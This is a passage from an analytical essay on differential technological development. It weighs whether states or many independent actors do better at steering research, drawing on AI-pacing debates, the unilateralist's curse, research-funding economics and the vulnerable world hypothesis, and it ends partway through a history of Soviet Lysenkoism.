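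Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a company that pauses for six weeks can lose much of its lead over its rivals while giving everyone else only a few more days to prepare. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much a company has given up. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be moving on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

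The estimate of two to three days covers only the slowing, not whatever the reassigned employees achieve or any influence on other companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that this influence is strong. Amodei asks new recruits who came because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But Amodei also concedes that a company has more of this influence when it is ahead, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Overall, Anthropic's existence could therefore make AI development safer, faster, or both, and a forecast about one delay can't show which.

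### If someone else will build it anyway

Some people would say that one actor's refusal to do something doesn't delay it by even two or three days, because another actor will do it instead. If this were always true, individuals' choices would make no difference to technology, and nobody would need to worry about which technologies they favoured.

Bostrom replies that it still matters when a technology is developed, by whom and in what setting. In a footnote that *Differential technological development* reproduces, he adds that scientists almost never raise the objection when a government proposes to *increase* their funding, even though the extra money would also be wasted if researchers abroad would do the work anyway. One explanation he offers is that researchers are biased towards arguments that bring them money.

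In Bostrom's other, less insulting explanation, a technology gives a small benefit to its inventors and the country that sponsors them, but does more harm to the world as a whole. A scientist who cares about everyone may still build it if they believe the harm will happen regardless, since refusing would lose the benefit without preventing the harm. Bostrom parodies this with a scientist who announces that a device will soon destroy the world, but that fortunately "we got the grant to build it!"

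The scientist's reasoning is sound only if taking part adds almost nothing to the harm. If the harm is a thousand times the benefit, the scientist should refuse if taking part raises the probability of harm by more than one in a thousand. People who say that someone else will build it have rarely shown that their own contribution is that small. But a junior researcher in a crowded field may well be below the threshold.

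Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), makes the related argument that declining to build AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". This argument depends on Bostrom's point that it matters who develops a technology, not on the claim that restraint is futile. Bostrom's point can be a reason to hold back or to take part, depending on whether the company is more careful than those who would replace it. Every competitor has an incentive to believe that it is more careful, but if five companies each join a race because they think themselves the most careful, at least four of them are mistaken.

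A company that doubted its case for continuing would still lose out by stopping alone. That is why 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) for tools that would let companies and countries slow down together.

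## Why might one authority's mistake be worse than many people's mistakes?

Individuals and states both inevitably favour some technologies over others, so both will sometimes neglect research that turns out to matter. Critics of enforcement believe that a state's neglect does more damage because it can leave nobody doing the work. Much of their reasoning comes from mid-twentieth-century arguments about central planning. Those arguments had little to do with dangerous technology, so the reasoning needs some adjustment before it applies here.

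### What a planner doesn't know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner can have the knowledge a good plan requires, because many people each hold small pieces of it. Much of it is knowledge of particular circumstances rather than science, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty, or a factory manager's knowledge that a machine is standing idle. Officials can't collect such knowledge as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in place or quality, and those differences may determine the right decision.

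Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot", who can learn what he needs to know about the rest of the economy from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has discovered a new use for the metal.

Research depends on local knowledge too. The head of a laboratory knows which assistant is good at a difficult technique and which failed experiment looked promising. A ministry that assigned projects from a distance would not know most of this. Hayek's argument is therefore a good reason to let laboratories decide how to do their work, and often what to work on.

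Hayek's argument for decentralised decisions is much weaker as a reason to think that laboratories are better than a government at judging which technologies are dangerous. He conceded that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best command of *scientific* knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose the experts. Prices don't help much either, because they mostly reflect needs that people are already paying to meet. Few people will pay today for a remedy for a disease that does not exist yet.

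### Science as a jigsaw puzzle

In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) made a similar argument about research itself. He imagined a group of helpers trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. They would be fastest working on one puzzle in sight of each other, so that whenever someone fitted a piece, the others could look for the next step it made possible. Dividing the pieces among them would be useless, because few of any one helper's pieces would fit together, and giving each helper a complete copy would be little better than having one person do it. If one person directed them all, the group could do no more than that person could think of.

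Scientists do the same thing by reading each other's published results. Polanyi thought nobody could steer this process towards public benefit, because the benefits are too hard to foresee. In January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about practical uses of relativity, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded within months. He concluded: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

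If that is right, a state that enforces differential development will succeed only in slowing technologies down. But the second half of the claim is too strong. The atomic bomb came from a government project that directed scientists towards a particular goal. Polanyi allowed for emergencies in which scientists willingly accept such direction, and he deliberately excluded industrial and government laboratories, which develop many of the technologies that now cause concern. He was also interested in how fast science advances, but faster progress is no advantage if the result turns out to be a weapon.

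Polanyi's account is also a problem for critics of enforcement because he did not want scientists to judge independently of each other. Referees and appointment committees apply shared standards of what is plausible. Polanyi accepted that they would sometimes suppress original work, since he thought only such standards could keep out cranks. He argued that it makes no difference whether research money comes from a few sources or many, as long as they all follow scientific opinion. But then if scientific opinion wrongly rejects a remedy, none of them will fund it.

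### When several attempts are better than one

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) examines when the US Air Force should pay for several competing designs of the same thing. Richard Nelson was an economist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells a numerical example that Nelson published in 1961.

The Air Force wants a new fighter and can't tell from drawings which designs are good. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The prototype has a 40 per cent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor, and getting it to work takes another $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds several prototypes at once and any of them is good, it finishes a good one.

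| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month also costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Up to three in turn | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

The second prototype costs $10 million and saves an expected $12 million by reducing the chance of being stuck with a poor design from 60 to 36 per cent. A third saves just $7.2 million more, so it is worth building only if time matters too.

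Parallel work is wasteful when early estimates are good, when prototypes are expensive compared with the rest of the project, or when there is no hurry. For example, if the designers could pick a good design nine times out of ten, a second prototype would save only $4.5 million. Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another and stopping at the first good one, which is the cheapest strategy in the table. Building two at once is better than this only if a month's delay costs more than about half a million dollars. Delaying a remedy for something that is already spreading would cost far more.

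*Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which some duplication of research is worthwhile because it makes success more likely, but competing firms may duplicate too much.

Nelson's model often gives a good reason to run several projects, but it doesn't require several decision-makers, since the Air Force could pay for all the prototypes itself. In 1942 the American government was backing five ways of making material for an atomic bomb, and the experts' ranking of them changed several times between 1940 and 1943. A single authority that knows it is ignorant can therefore protect itself by backing several approaches. It won't do this when it is confidently wrong, because it won't build even one prototype of something it considers worthless.

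### Twenty funders and one authority

Suppose most experts wrongly consider a line of protective research a dead end, and anyone assessing it has only a 10 per cent chance of seeing its value. A single authority that decides for everyone then has a 10 per cent chance of backing it. If 20 funders decide independently, the chance that they all reject it is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent, so the chance that at least one backs it is about 88 per cent.

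The funders are no better than the authority at judging research, and they don't spend more on this line on average. An average of two funders out of 20 will back it, which is a tenth of the total budget if their budgets are equal. If the authority puts everyone to work on the line whenever it approves, it also spends a tenth of the budget on it on average, but it has a 10 per cent chance of spending everything and a 90 per cent chance of spending nothing. This is worse if the first team contributes much more than the twentieth, which is likely when the main aim is to find out whether a neglected idea works at all.

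The comparison applies only to an authority that can stop everyone else. If a government declines to pay, the 20 funders can still back the research, and the chance that at least one does remains 88 per cent. By the same arithmetic, independent choice is riskier when one backer is enough to cause harm. If 20 actors each have a 10 per cent chance of approving a catastrophic experiment, at least one of them is very likely to approve it.

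The figure of 88 per cent depends heavily on the funders deciding independently. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that all 20 share one judgement, perhaps because they consult the same reviewers. If they do, they are as likely to miss the research as the single authority, so the overall chance that someone backs it falls to about 49 per cent. That is still much higher than 10 per cent, but it is only about what six or seven fully independent funders would achieve.

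### Budgets, permits and better information

The example assumes that one funder can afford the research. If the work needs the budgets of three funders, the chance that enough of them back it independently is 32 per cent. If it needs five, the chance falls to 4 per cent, and the single authority does better because it can pay for the whole project whenever it recognises the project's value. Decentralised choice therefore helps most with cheap, early work. An encouraging result may then persuade other funders to join in, as Polanyi's helpers do when someone fits a new piece. But some remedies, such as a vaccine that needs very large clinical trials, can't be developed far on a small budget.

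The example also assumes that the funders can get what they need. Suppose the research requires samples of a virus that only one agency can release, and that the agency agrees half the time. The chance that anyone does the work then falls from 88 to 44 per cent, and adding funders cannot raise it above 50. If each funder had its own supplier, and each supplier independently agreed half the time, the chance would be 64 per cent. The chance is lowest if the single agency releases samples only for research it believes in. With the same 10 per cent chance of recognising the value of this research, it would reduce the chance that anyone does the work to 9 per cent, slightly lower than under the single authority. A private company that controls an essential material or machine can have the same effect.

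An authority with better information might make fewer mistakes, but it would need far fewer to match many separate funders. It would have to recognise the neglected research 88 per cent of the time to match 20 fully independent funders, or 49 per cent of the time if those funders had a 50 per cent chance of all sharing one judgement. Past forecasting records give little reason to expect governments in general to have such a large advantage, although a government with secret intelligence about a particular threat might have it.

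A single authority could instead collect and combine many people's judgements. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine this possibility for hiring, where the worry is that every employer will use the same algorithm to rank applicants. They simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates whose quality the firms could only estimate roughly. Firms hired better people when each made its own estimate than when all relied on one shared estimate. They did slightly better still when all used the average of their separate estimates, because every decision then drew on all the information.

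This is a strong objection to the idea that one decision-maker must know less than many. Hedden and Raghavan say it is unclear whether such pooling is feasible, since somebody still has to produce the separate estimates. Averaging is also unreliable for neglected research. The firms' estimates in the simulation were correct on average, so combining them cancelled out the errors. In the example of the 20 funders, most people are wrong about the research, so combining their views would give the majority's mistake more weight. If the authority asked 20 independent advisers and followed the majority, it would approve the work less than once in a million times.

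The authority would do as well as the 20 funders if it paid for any project that at least one adviser supported. This needn't cost more, because the funders together also pay for every project that any one of them supports. But an official who has to justify each grant may find it hard to defend a project that 19 of 20 advisers rejected, whereas an independent funder doesn't need the other 19 to agree.

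### Markets crowd into the same lines

Markets may not produce much variety either. The economist Daron Acemoglu gives the main version of this reply in *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2012), where he asks why carmakers spent decades improving petrol engines when many people expected alternatives to eventually have a large market.

Suppose one technology is in use now and another may replace it later. Someone who improves the current technology can sell the improvement immediately. Someone who improves the future one has to wait, and by the time there is a market, a competitor will probably have made something better. Patents don't solve this, because an inventor who goes far enough beyond an earlier invention usually owes the earlier inventor nothing. Society still gains from the early work, since later inventors build on it, but the person who did it gets little or no reward. Researchers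 therefore concentrate on the technology already in use.

Acemoglu's simplest model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the future technology takes over in the next period, an 80 per cent chance that someone else improves on any invention before then, and each improvement raises quality by a quarter. An inventor expects to earn 11 times as much from a success with the current technology as from one with the future technology, but to society it is worth less than three times as much. As it becomes more likely that someone else will improve on an invention, the inventor's best choice moves towards working only on the current technology, while society's moves towards more work on the future one.

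Much protective research resembles work on the future technology, because nobody will buy the remedy until the danger arrives. So the market may neglect such work even if every firm decides for itself and many expect the danger. Each of the 20 funders in the example would then have less than a 10 per cent chance of backing the research. If that chance fell to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of them backed it would be 18 per cent, not much better than the single authority's 10 per cent.

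Acemoglu finds that differences among researchers partly offset this. Some are unusually good at working on the future technology, some expect the change sooner than others do, and some care about things other than money. Enough of these differences will draw some people into the neglected work, and a modest amount of variety raises economic growth in the model. Acemoglu suggests that this may be a reason to have universities and other non-profit laboratories, where researchers can follow their own interests, but also notes that there could be too much variety if it benefits researchers more than society.

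Acemoglu's argument is a good reply to the view that free markets automatically spread research across all the useful possibilities, but it is less clear that it supports state enforcement. Acemoglu compares the market with an ideal planner who knows how likely each change is, and Hayek had complained that economists who give all the relevant knowledge to a single mind "assume the problem away". A real government might share the market's preference for technologies that already have users. Researchers with unusual beliefs can offset this bias only if they are free to act on those beliefs, and a state that decides for everyone removes that freedom. A government could avoid both problems by paying for the neglected work without forbidding anything else.

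Competitors working on the same problem can also choose approaches that are too similar. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) shows why this happens in winner-take-all contests. Suppose two firms are looking for a cure worth $100 million, and each has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. If they use the same approach, they succeed or fail together, so the chance of a cure is 50 per cent. If one switches to an unrelated approach that is just as promising, the chance rises to 75 per cent, which adds $25 million in expected value. But if the firms split the prize when both succeed, the firm that switches gains only half of this, because its rival also becomes more likely to win alone. If the unrelated approach costs an extra $15 million, the firm won't switch, even though society would benefit.

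Firms may also copy each other's *judgements* for good reasons. Hedden and Raghavan describe a model in which each employer does best by adopting a shared ranking of candidates that is slightly more accurate than its own. Yet the employers hire worse people overall than if each had kept its own ranking, because they lose their separate information. The loss is usually modest, and it occurs without anyone forcing the employers to share a ranking.

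Evidence from real research suggests that scientists do crowd into the same topics, but it doesn't show how much protective work this prevents. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But papers that used AI covered a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower than other papers, apparently because AI is easiest to use where data are plentiful. The difference is small, and narrower coverage doesn't necessarily mean that anyone neglected something important. Still, it suggests that a tool can help each scientist's career while drawing many of them towards the same subjects.

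*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that the variety of topics within AI research had stopped growing, and that work involving private companies was less varied than university work. Companies concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power. The paper predates the recent boom in AI, but its findings fit Acemoglu's suggestion that universities can supply variety that the market doesn't.

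### How independent is independent?

Nobody has measured how often research funders share a judgement, so the 50 per cent in the example is only an illustration. It would be hard to measure, because funders can agree without influencing each other. Two funders who each back a random tenth of all proposals will agree on about 82 per cent of them, mostly because each rejects nine in ten. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a related point about AI models, which may agree more often than chance predicts because they all tend to succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Whether two models agree "too much" therefore depends on how often we assume independent models would agree.

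Something similar could happen with research. Suppose each funder has a 1 per cent chance of recognising the value of half of all neglected remedies, and a 19 per cent chance with the other half. The average is still 10 per cent, and no funder copies another. But the chance that at least one of 20 funders backs a given remedy is now 58 per cent, not 88, because they all tend to miss the difficult ones. A patient who needs a missed remedy is equally badly off whether the funders copied each other or all found the same evidence unconvincing. Separating the funders would help in the first case, but in the second they would need new evidence or people with different training.

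Having many researchers does not guarantee reliable results either. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) compared 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect genes with the results of large automated experiments. Claims from centralised research communities were less likely to be confirmed. A claim can therefore be doubtful despite many supporting papers if those papers come from closely connected researchers.

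Adding decision-makers helps little if they think alike, although the argument against enforcement is often put as a preference for many over one. If there is a 50 per cent chance that funders share a judgement, 20 funders have a 49 per cent chance of backing the neglected research, and 200 have a 55 per cent chance. Halving the chance of a shared judgement raises the figure for 20 funders to 68 per cent. If a government divided its research budget among 20 offices that all followed one panel's advice, the chance would still be 10 per cent. Four funders who reached their own conclusions would have a 34 per cent chance, provided that nobody could stop them.

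## When do many independent choosers do more harm than one authority?

The freedom that lets a funder back a neglected remedy also lets a laboratory release something dangerous. Suppose 20 well-meaning laboratories could each release a modified organism that would do great harm, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one releases the organism.

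A single authority with equally good judgement would release it only 5 per cent of the time. The 20 laboratories could match that only if each made the mistake about once in 390 cases.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem and built a simple model of it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They assume that any one actor can take a given step alone, that every actor wants to serve the common good, and that the step is equally good or bad whoever takes it. Each actor estimates the step's value independently and is as likely to overestimate it as to underestimate it. If each actor has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, the probability that at least one of *N* actors takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which approaches 1 as *N* grows.

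Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The average of the estimates would usually be fairly accurate, but the most optimistic actor decides what happens. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the goods are worth.

Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it had almost none until 1859, when a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Other cases are harder to judge. Probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s, when the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may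 be too soon to say whether publishing it did more harm than good.

In the model, the curse is strongest for steps that are only moderately harmful. If 20 actors' errors are normally distributed, the chance that at least one of them takes a harmful step is 97 per cent when the harm equals one standard deviation of those errors. The chance falls to 37 per cent at two standard deviations and below 3 per cent at three, because errors that large are rare. Well-meaning people are therefore unlikely to cause a disaster that is obvious in advance. This conclusion is less reassuring for new technologies, where errors may be very large.

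The curse also weakens if the actors tend to make the same errors. If there is a 50 per cent chance that all 20 laboratories share one judgement, the chance of a release falls from 64 to about 35 per cent. Shared judgement makes it less likely that someone will pursue a neglected remedy, but it gives some protection against hazards.

### Holding back without being forced

As an alternative to a single authority, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting. They suggest three ways to do this.

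The first is to share information and reasoning before deciding. This may resolve the disagreement, but it helps little when the information itself is dangerous, such as a method for making a virus spread through the air.

Secondly, each actor can allow for the curse privately by asking, "If I turn out to be the only one who thinks this is a good idea, is it still a good idea?" In one version of the model, four actors do best if they act only when they estimate a step's value at one unit or more. For a step that does one unit of harm, this rule reduces the chance that someone acts from about 50 to 9 per cent. For a step that does one unit of good, the chance falls only from nearly 100 to 94 per cent, because one willing actor is still enough. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise argues that the curse affects only some agents, depending on how they reason.

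The third way is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, since it leaves one chance of error instead of many. A majority vote is more reliable. If 20 laboratories each have an independent 5 per cent chance of error, a majority will wrongly approve the release less than once in a billion votes. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed its safety. The suspension held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

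All these methods depend on people following them voluntarily, so they do nothing about an actor who has never heard of the curse or who wants to do harm. Voting also requires deciding who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that if only those able to take a step can vote on it, the vote may exclude people who never developed the means to take it because they considered it harmful.

Obeying national law may not protect against global hazards, because the country with the most favourable view of a technology is the most likely to permit it. If 20 countries each have one authority, and each authority independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly allowing a release, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will allow it. A single authority has its full advantage only if it can bind everyone able to cause the harm.

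Another objection to conformity is that dissenters have often been right in the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with access to them presumably opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people sometimes invoke the curse to try to stop others from acting. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the dissenters who succeeded better than those who did damage. They add that people in the past may have deferred too much to authority, in which case the curse would have offset that bias. This seems a reasonable defence of their model, but it means we can't tell from the model alone whether a particular field needs more or less conformity.

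### One willing actor can also do good

Sandberg points out that the curse becomes a blessing when the act is beneficial. One willing funder may be enough to start work on a protective technology, so 20 independent funders had an 88 per cent chance of backing the neglected remedy in the earlier example. Having many free actors therefore makes useful remedies more likely as well as hazards.

When any one actor can block a project, adding more actors makes a wrongful refusal more likely. If a vaccine trial needs permission from 20 offices, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues regard such vetoes as another form of the curse. Their example is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. A state can therefore obstruct protective research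 even if no central authority has decided that the research is worthless.

These results suggest that any willing funder should be free to pursue a remedy, while a hazard should require several approvals. But applying these rules requires someone to tell remedies from hazards. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defences, but could also help someone build a weapon.

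### One approval or two

A reviewer who can't reliably tell good projects from bad ones has to risk either approving bad projects or rejecting good ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how an organisation's structure affects these mistakes. In a "hierarchy", a project needs approval at every level, while in a "polyarchy" it needs approval from only one of several separate decision-makers.

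Suppose each of two independent reviewers passes 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones.

| Rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 64% | 9% |
| Either may approve | 96% | 51% |

The permissive rule accepts 32 percentage points more of the good projects, but also 42 points more of the bad ones. When good and bad projects are equally common, it does better only if a bad project loses less than about 76% of what a good one gains.

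Most proposed research is probably not dangerous, which favours the permissive rule. If only one project in 100 is bad, that rule does better unless a bad project does more than about 75 times as much harm as a good one does good. For most research, this is a strong argument for letting people look for another funder after a rejection. But a pandemic could easily exceed that threshold, so the stricter rule can be better for experiments with dangerous pathogens, even if very few of them would go wrong.

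Intermediate arrangements are also possible. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) examined how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require, given that each extra evaluation uses resources. With three independent reviewers of the same quality as before, requiring two approvals would accept about 90 per cent of good projects and 22 per cent of bad ones. Both rates are better than a single reviewer's, but three people have to read every proposal.

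These examples hold the quality of the reviewers fixed. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time in a centralised system, where a very capable person at the top can strongly affect appointments. An authority that is competent on average may therefore judge poorly for a long period.

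### Where bans work

An authority reduces the number of people who can release a hazard only if it can enforce its decisions. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but failed because code was too easy to move across borders.

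Nielsen compares imperfect bans to door locks, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. If a ban stopped 15 of the 20 laboratories, the chance of a release would fall from 64 to about 23 per cent. But that is still a large risk if one release is catastrophic. Cheap technologies give the most people the means to cause harm, and they are also the hardest to control with bans.

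### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom (2019) considers what would be needed if this problem became extreme. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as 15 per cent of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

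The hypothesis assumes that the world remains in what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes, the world can't reliably solve problems that require all countries to cooperate, and people have widely varying motives. A few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result. Discussion or voting would not stop them. This problem goes beyond the unilateralist's curse, in which everybody means well.

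Bostrom therefore argues that states would need extremely effective preventive policing. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out mass destruction and could not be deterred. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If each made one attempt, police could miss no more than about one attempt in 150,000 and still have a 95 per cent chance of stopping them all. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people might lower this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because it takes very few people to cause mass destruction with a sufficiently destructive technology.

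Policing within countries would not be enough, because one country that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger everyone else. States themselves may also be the danger, for instance if a new weapon gives a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first. Bostrom argues that preventing this would require global governance strong enough to make every state comply. Giving each state more control over its citizens might even make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

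The system would also have to exist before anyone knew it was needed. Building it would take years, but states might have only hours or days of warning if somebody published an easy method of mass destruction online. Bostrom suggests that states could build the system in advance without using it fully, but accepts that even this might make oppression more likely.

This is a different kind of control from choosing which research may proceed. Bostrom argues that, with both kinds of governance in place, it would be safe to continue technological development even if the hypothesis were true. The state would need to recognise preparations for mass destruction, but it would not need to predict the effects of every line of research. His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, so it falls well short of justifying state choice between ordinary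 research programmes.

Some measures are much less drastic. For example, a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own synthesis machines. Fewer people could then make a dangerous virus, but many laboratories could still work on vaccines. This would not help if the dangerous technology needed only common materials.

### Is the cure worse?

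A world government strong enough to prevent catastrophe could also cause one. Bostrom acknowledges that such a government would be a single point of failure and that, if captured by a harmful ideology, it might never let anyone try an alternative. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state might not reduce existential risk and could increase it.

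The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He objected that Bostrom looked for new benefits of stronger governance but not for new dangers. He worried that very unlikely but extreme scenarios make a poor basis for policy, partly because other extreme scenarios would favour less governance. He also doubted that small groups were becoming more destructive, since he had seen no data showing such a trend. He quoted Sandberg, who had found that the theoretical lethality of weapons rose very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were about equally lethal per dollar.

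The lack of any rise in the damage done by individuals is a good reason to doubt that the world has been growing more vulnerable. It is weaker evidence about future inventions, because the first easy method of mass destruction could appear without such a rise beforehand.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the hypothesis more seriously and has come to doubt that open exploration of basic science should continue forever. But Nielsen wants a response that keeps most of the benefits of liberal institutions, and is not at all sure that any benefit would be worth living under the surveillance Bostrom describes. The records of the Stasi and the KGB, the East German and Soviet secret police, are strong reasons to doubt that it would be.

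Nielsen asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats while protecting privacy and the freedom to do most research. Apple knows far more about its customers than the Stasi knew about most citizens, yet it seems to have done much less harm. Nielsen thinks surveillance could be much improved, because most existing systems have little outside oversight, rarely divide the work among bodies with different motives, and often face no competition.

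So far this is an aim without a design. The comparison with Apple is also limited, because a system meant to stop mass destruction, unlike Apple, would need the power to arrest people and couldn't let anyone opt out. In later notes on differential technological development, Nielsen predicts that surveillance will *increase* risk by default.

### Why free invention has mostly done good

Technology has done a lot of good, despite the danger that many free actors may pose. Matt Clancy gives three reasons for this in New Things Under the Sun, a newsletter about research on innovation.

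People usually invent things that they want to use or that others will buy, so most inventions benefit somebody. Invention also increasingly requires large teams of specialists, and people with useful aims can recruit them openly, while those who want to harm others have to work in secret or risk someone stopping them. Technological progress also provides better tools for preventing harm, such as tests that detect new pathogens in wastewater.

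Clancy doesn't claim that these tendencies make technology safe. Buyers may not know about a harm, or it may fall on other people, as with carbon emissions from fossil fuels. Nielsen makes a similar point with aircraft. Several early Comet jet airliners crashed, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets because passengers bore the danger and could see it. Markets do much less about harms that are delayed, hard to measure or spread across the public.

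Large organisations can also develop harmful technology in secret, and Clancy gives military research as an example. Authoritarian governments can use technology to oppress people. These exceptions are a reason not to trust a state with exclusive control of dangerous research, since states have the money and secrecy to do harmful work on a large scale.

The unilateralist's curse can be much weaker when a project needs a team. Suppose three of the 20 laboratories had to cooperate to release the organism, and each still had a 5 per cent chance of judging it safe. The chance that at least three would be willing is about 8 per cent, compared with 64 per cent when one is enough. Openness strengthens this protection, because potential collaborators can see what the project is for and refuse to join.

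Clancy worried that AI could weaken this protection by making advanced research accessible to small groups or even individuals. A disturbed person with moderate wealth might develop a biological weapon with the help of a language model trained on the scientific literature, even if the model had no harmful goals. If AI did the work of the other two laboratories, the chance of a release in the example would return to 64 per cent, even though nobody's judgement or motives had worsened.

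## Whose mistakes about technology have lasted longer?

The argument against enforcement depends heavily on how long mistakes last. In the earlier example of a hundred laboratories, free choice had the lower average loss only because the state took twenty years to reverse a mistake and a laboratory took two. Those figures were illustrative, but past cases can show whether they are roughly right.

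The cases are worth comparing by how much harm each mistake did, how long it persisted after evidence against it appeared, who corrected it, and whether anyone elsewhere continued the rejected work. The last point should matter most to critics of enforcement, since they fear that a state's mistake leaves nobody working on the remedy.

### Soviet genetics

In the 1920s the Soviet Union had some of the world's best geneticists, and its government supported them because it wanted better crops. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how the agronomist Trofim Lysenko rose to power over Soviet biology in the next twenty years, by the end of which the government had banned genetics.

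Lysenko promoted vernalisation, which meant chilling the seeds of winter crops and sowing them in spring. He claimed that this would greatly increase yields and that the plants would pass the change on to their offspring. Earlier researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had studied the technique without seeing higher yields. In 1929 several leading Soviet scientists called it promising but advised thorough tests before farmers adopted it widely. The authorities ignored this advice and ordered the technique's immediate use in 1931.

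By 1935 vernalisation had turned out to need an unrealistic amount of labour, and it could even do harm by reducing germination. Lysenko blamed enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin. He also offered quick results to a government that badly needed food. Geneticists said new crop varieties would take four or five years, and Lysenko said two or three. By 1948 he was promising Stalin 15,000 kilograms of wheat per hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 or 800.

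Soviet police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943. Even so, geneticists continued to teach, do research and criticise Lysenko until August 1948, when a conference that Stalin had approved declared genetics a pseudoscience. Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended the field. That autumn the authorities dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors, and several thousand people eventually lost their jobs or rank. Officials also destroyed textbooks and stocks of mutant strains.

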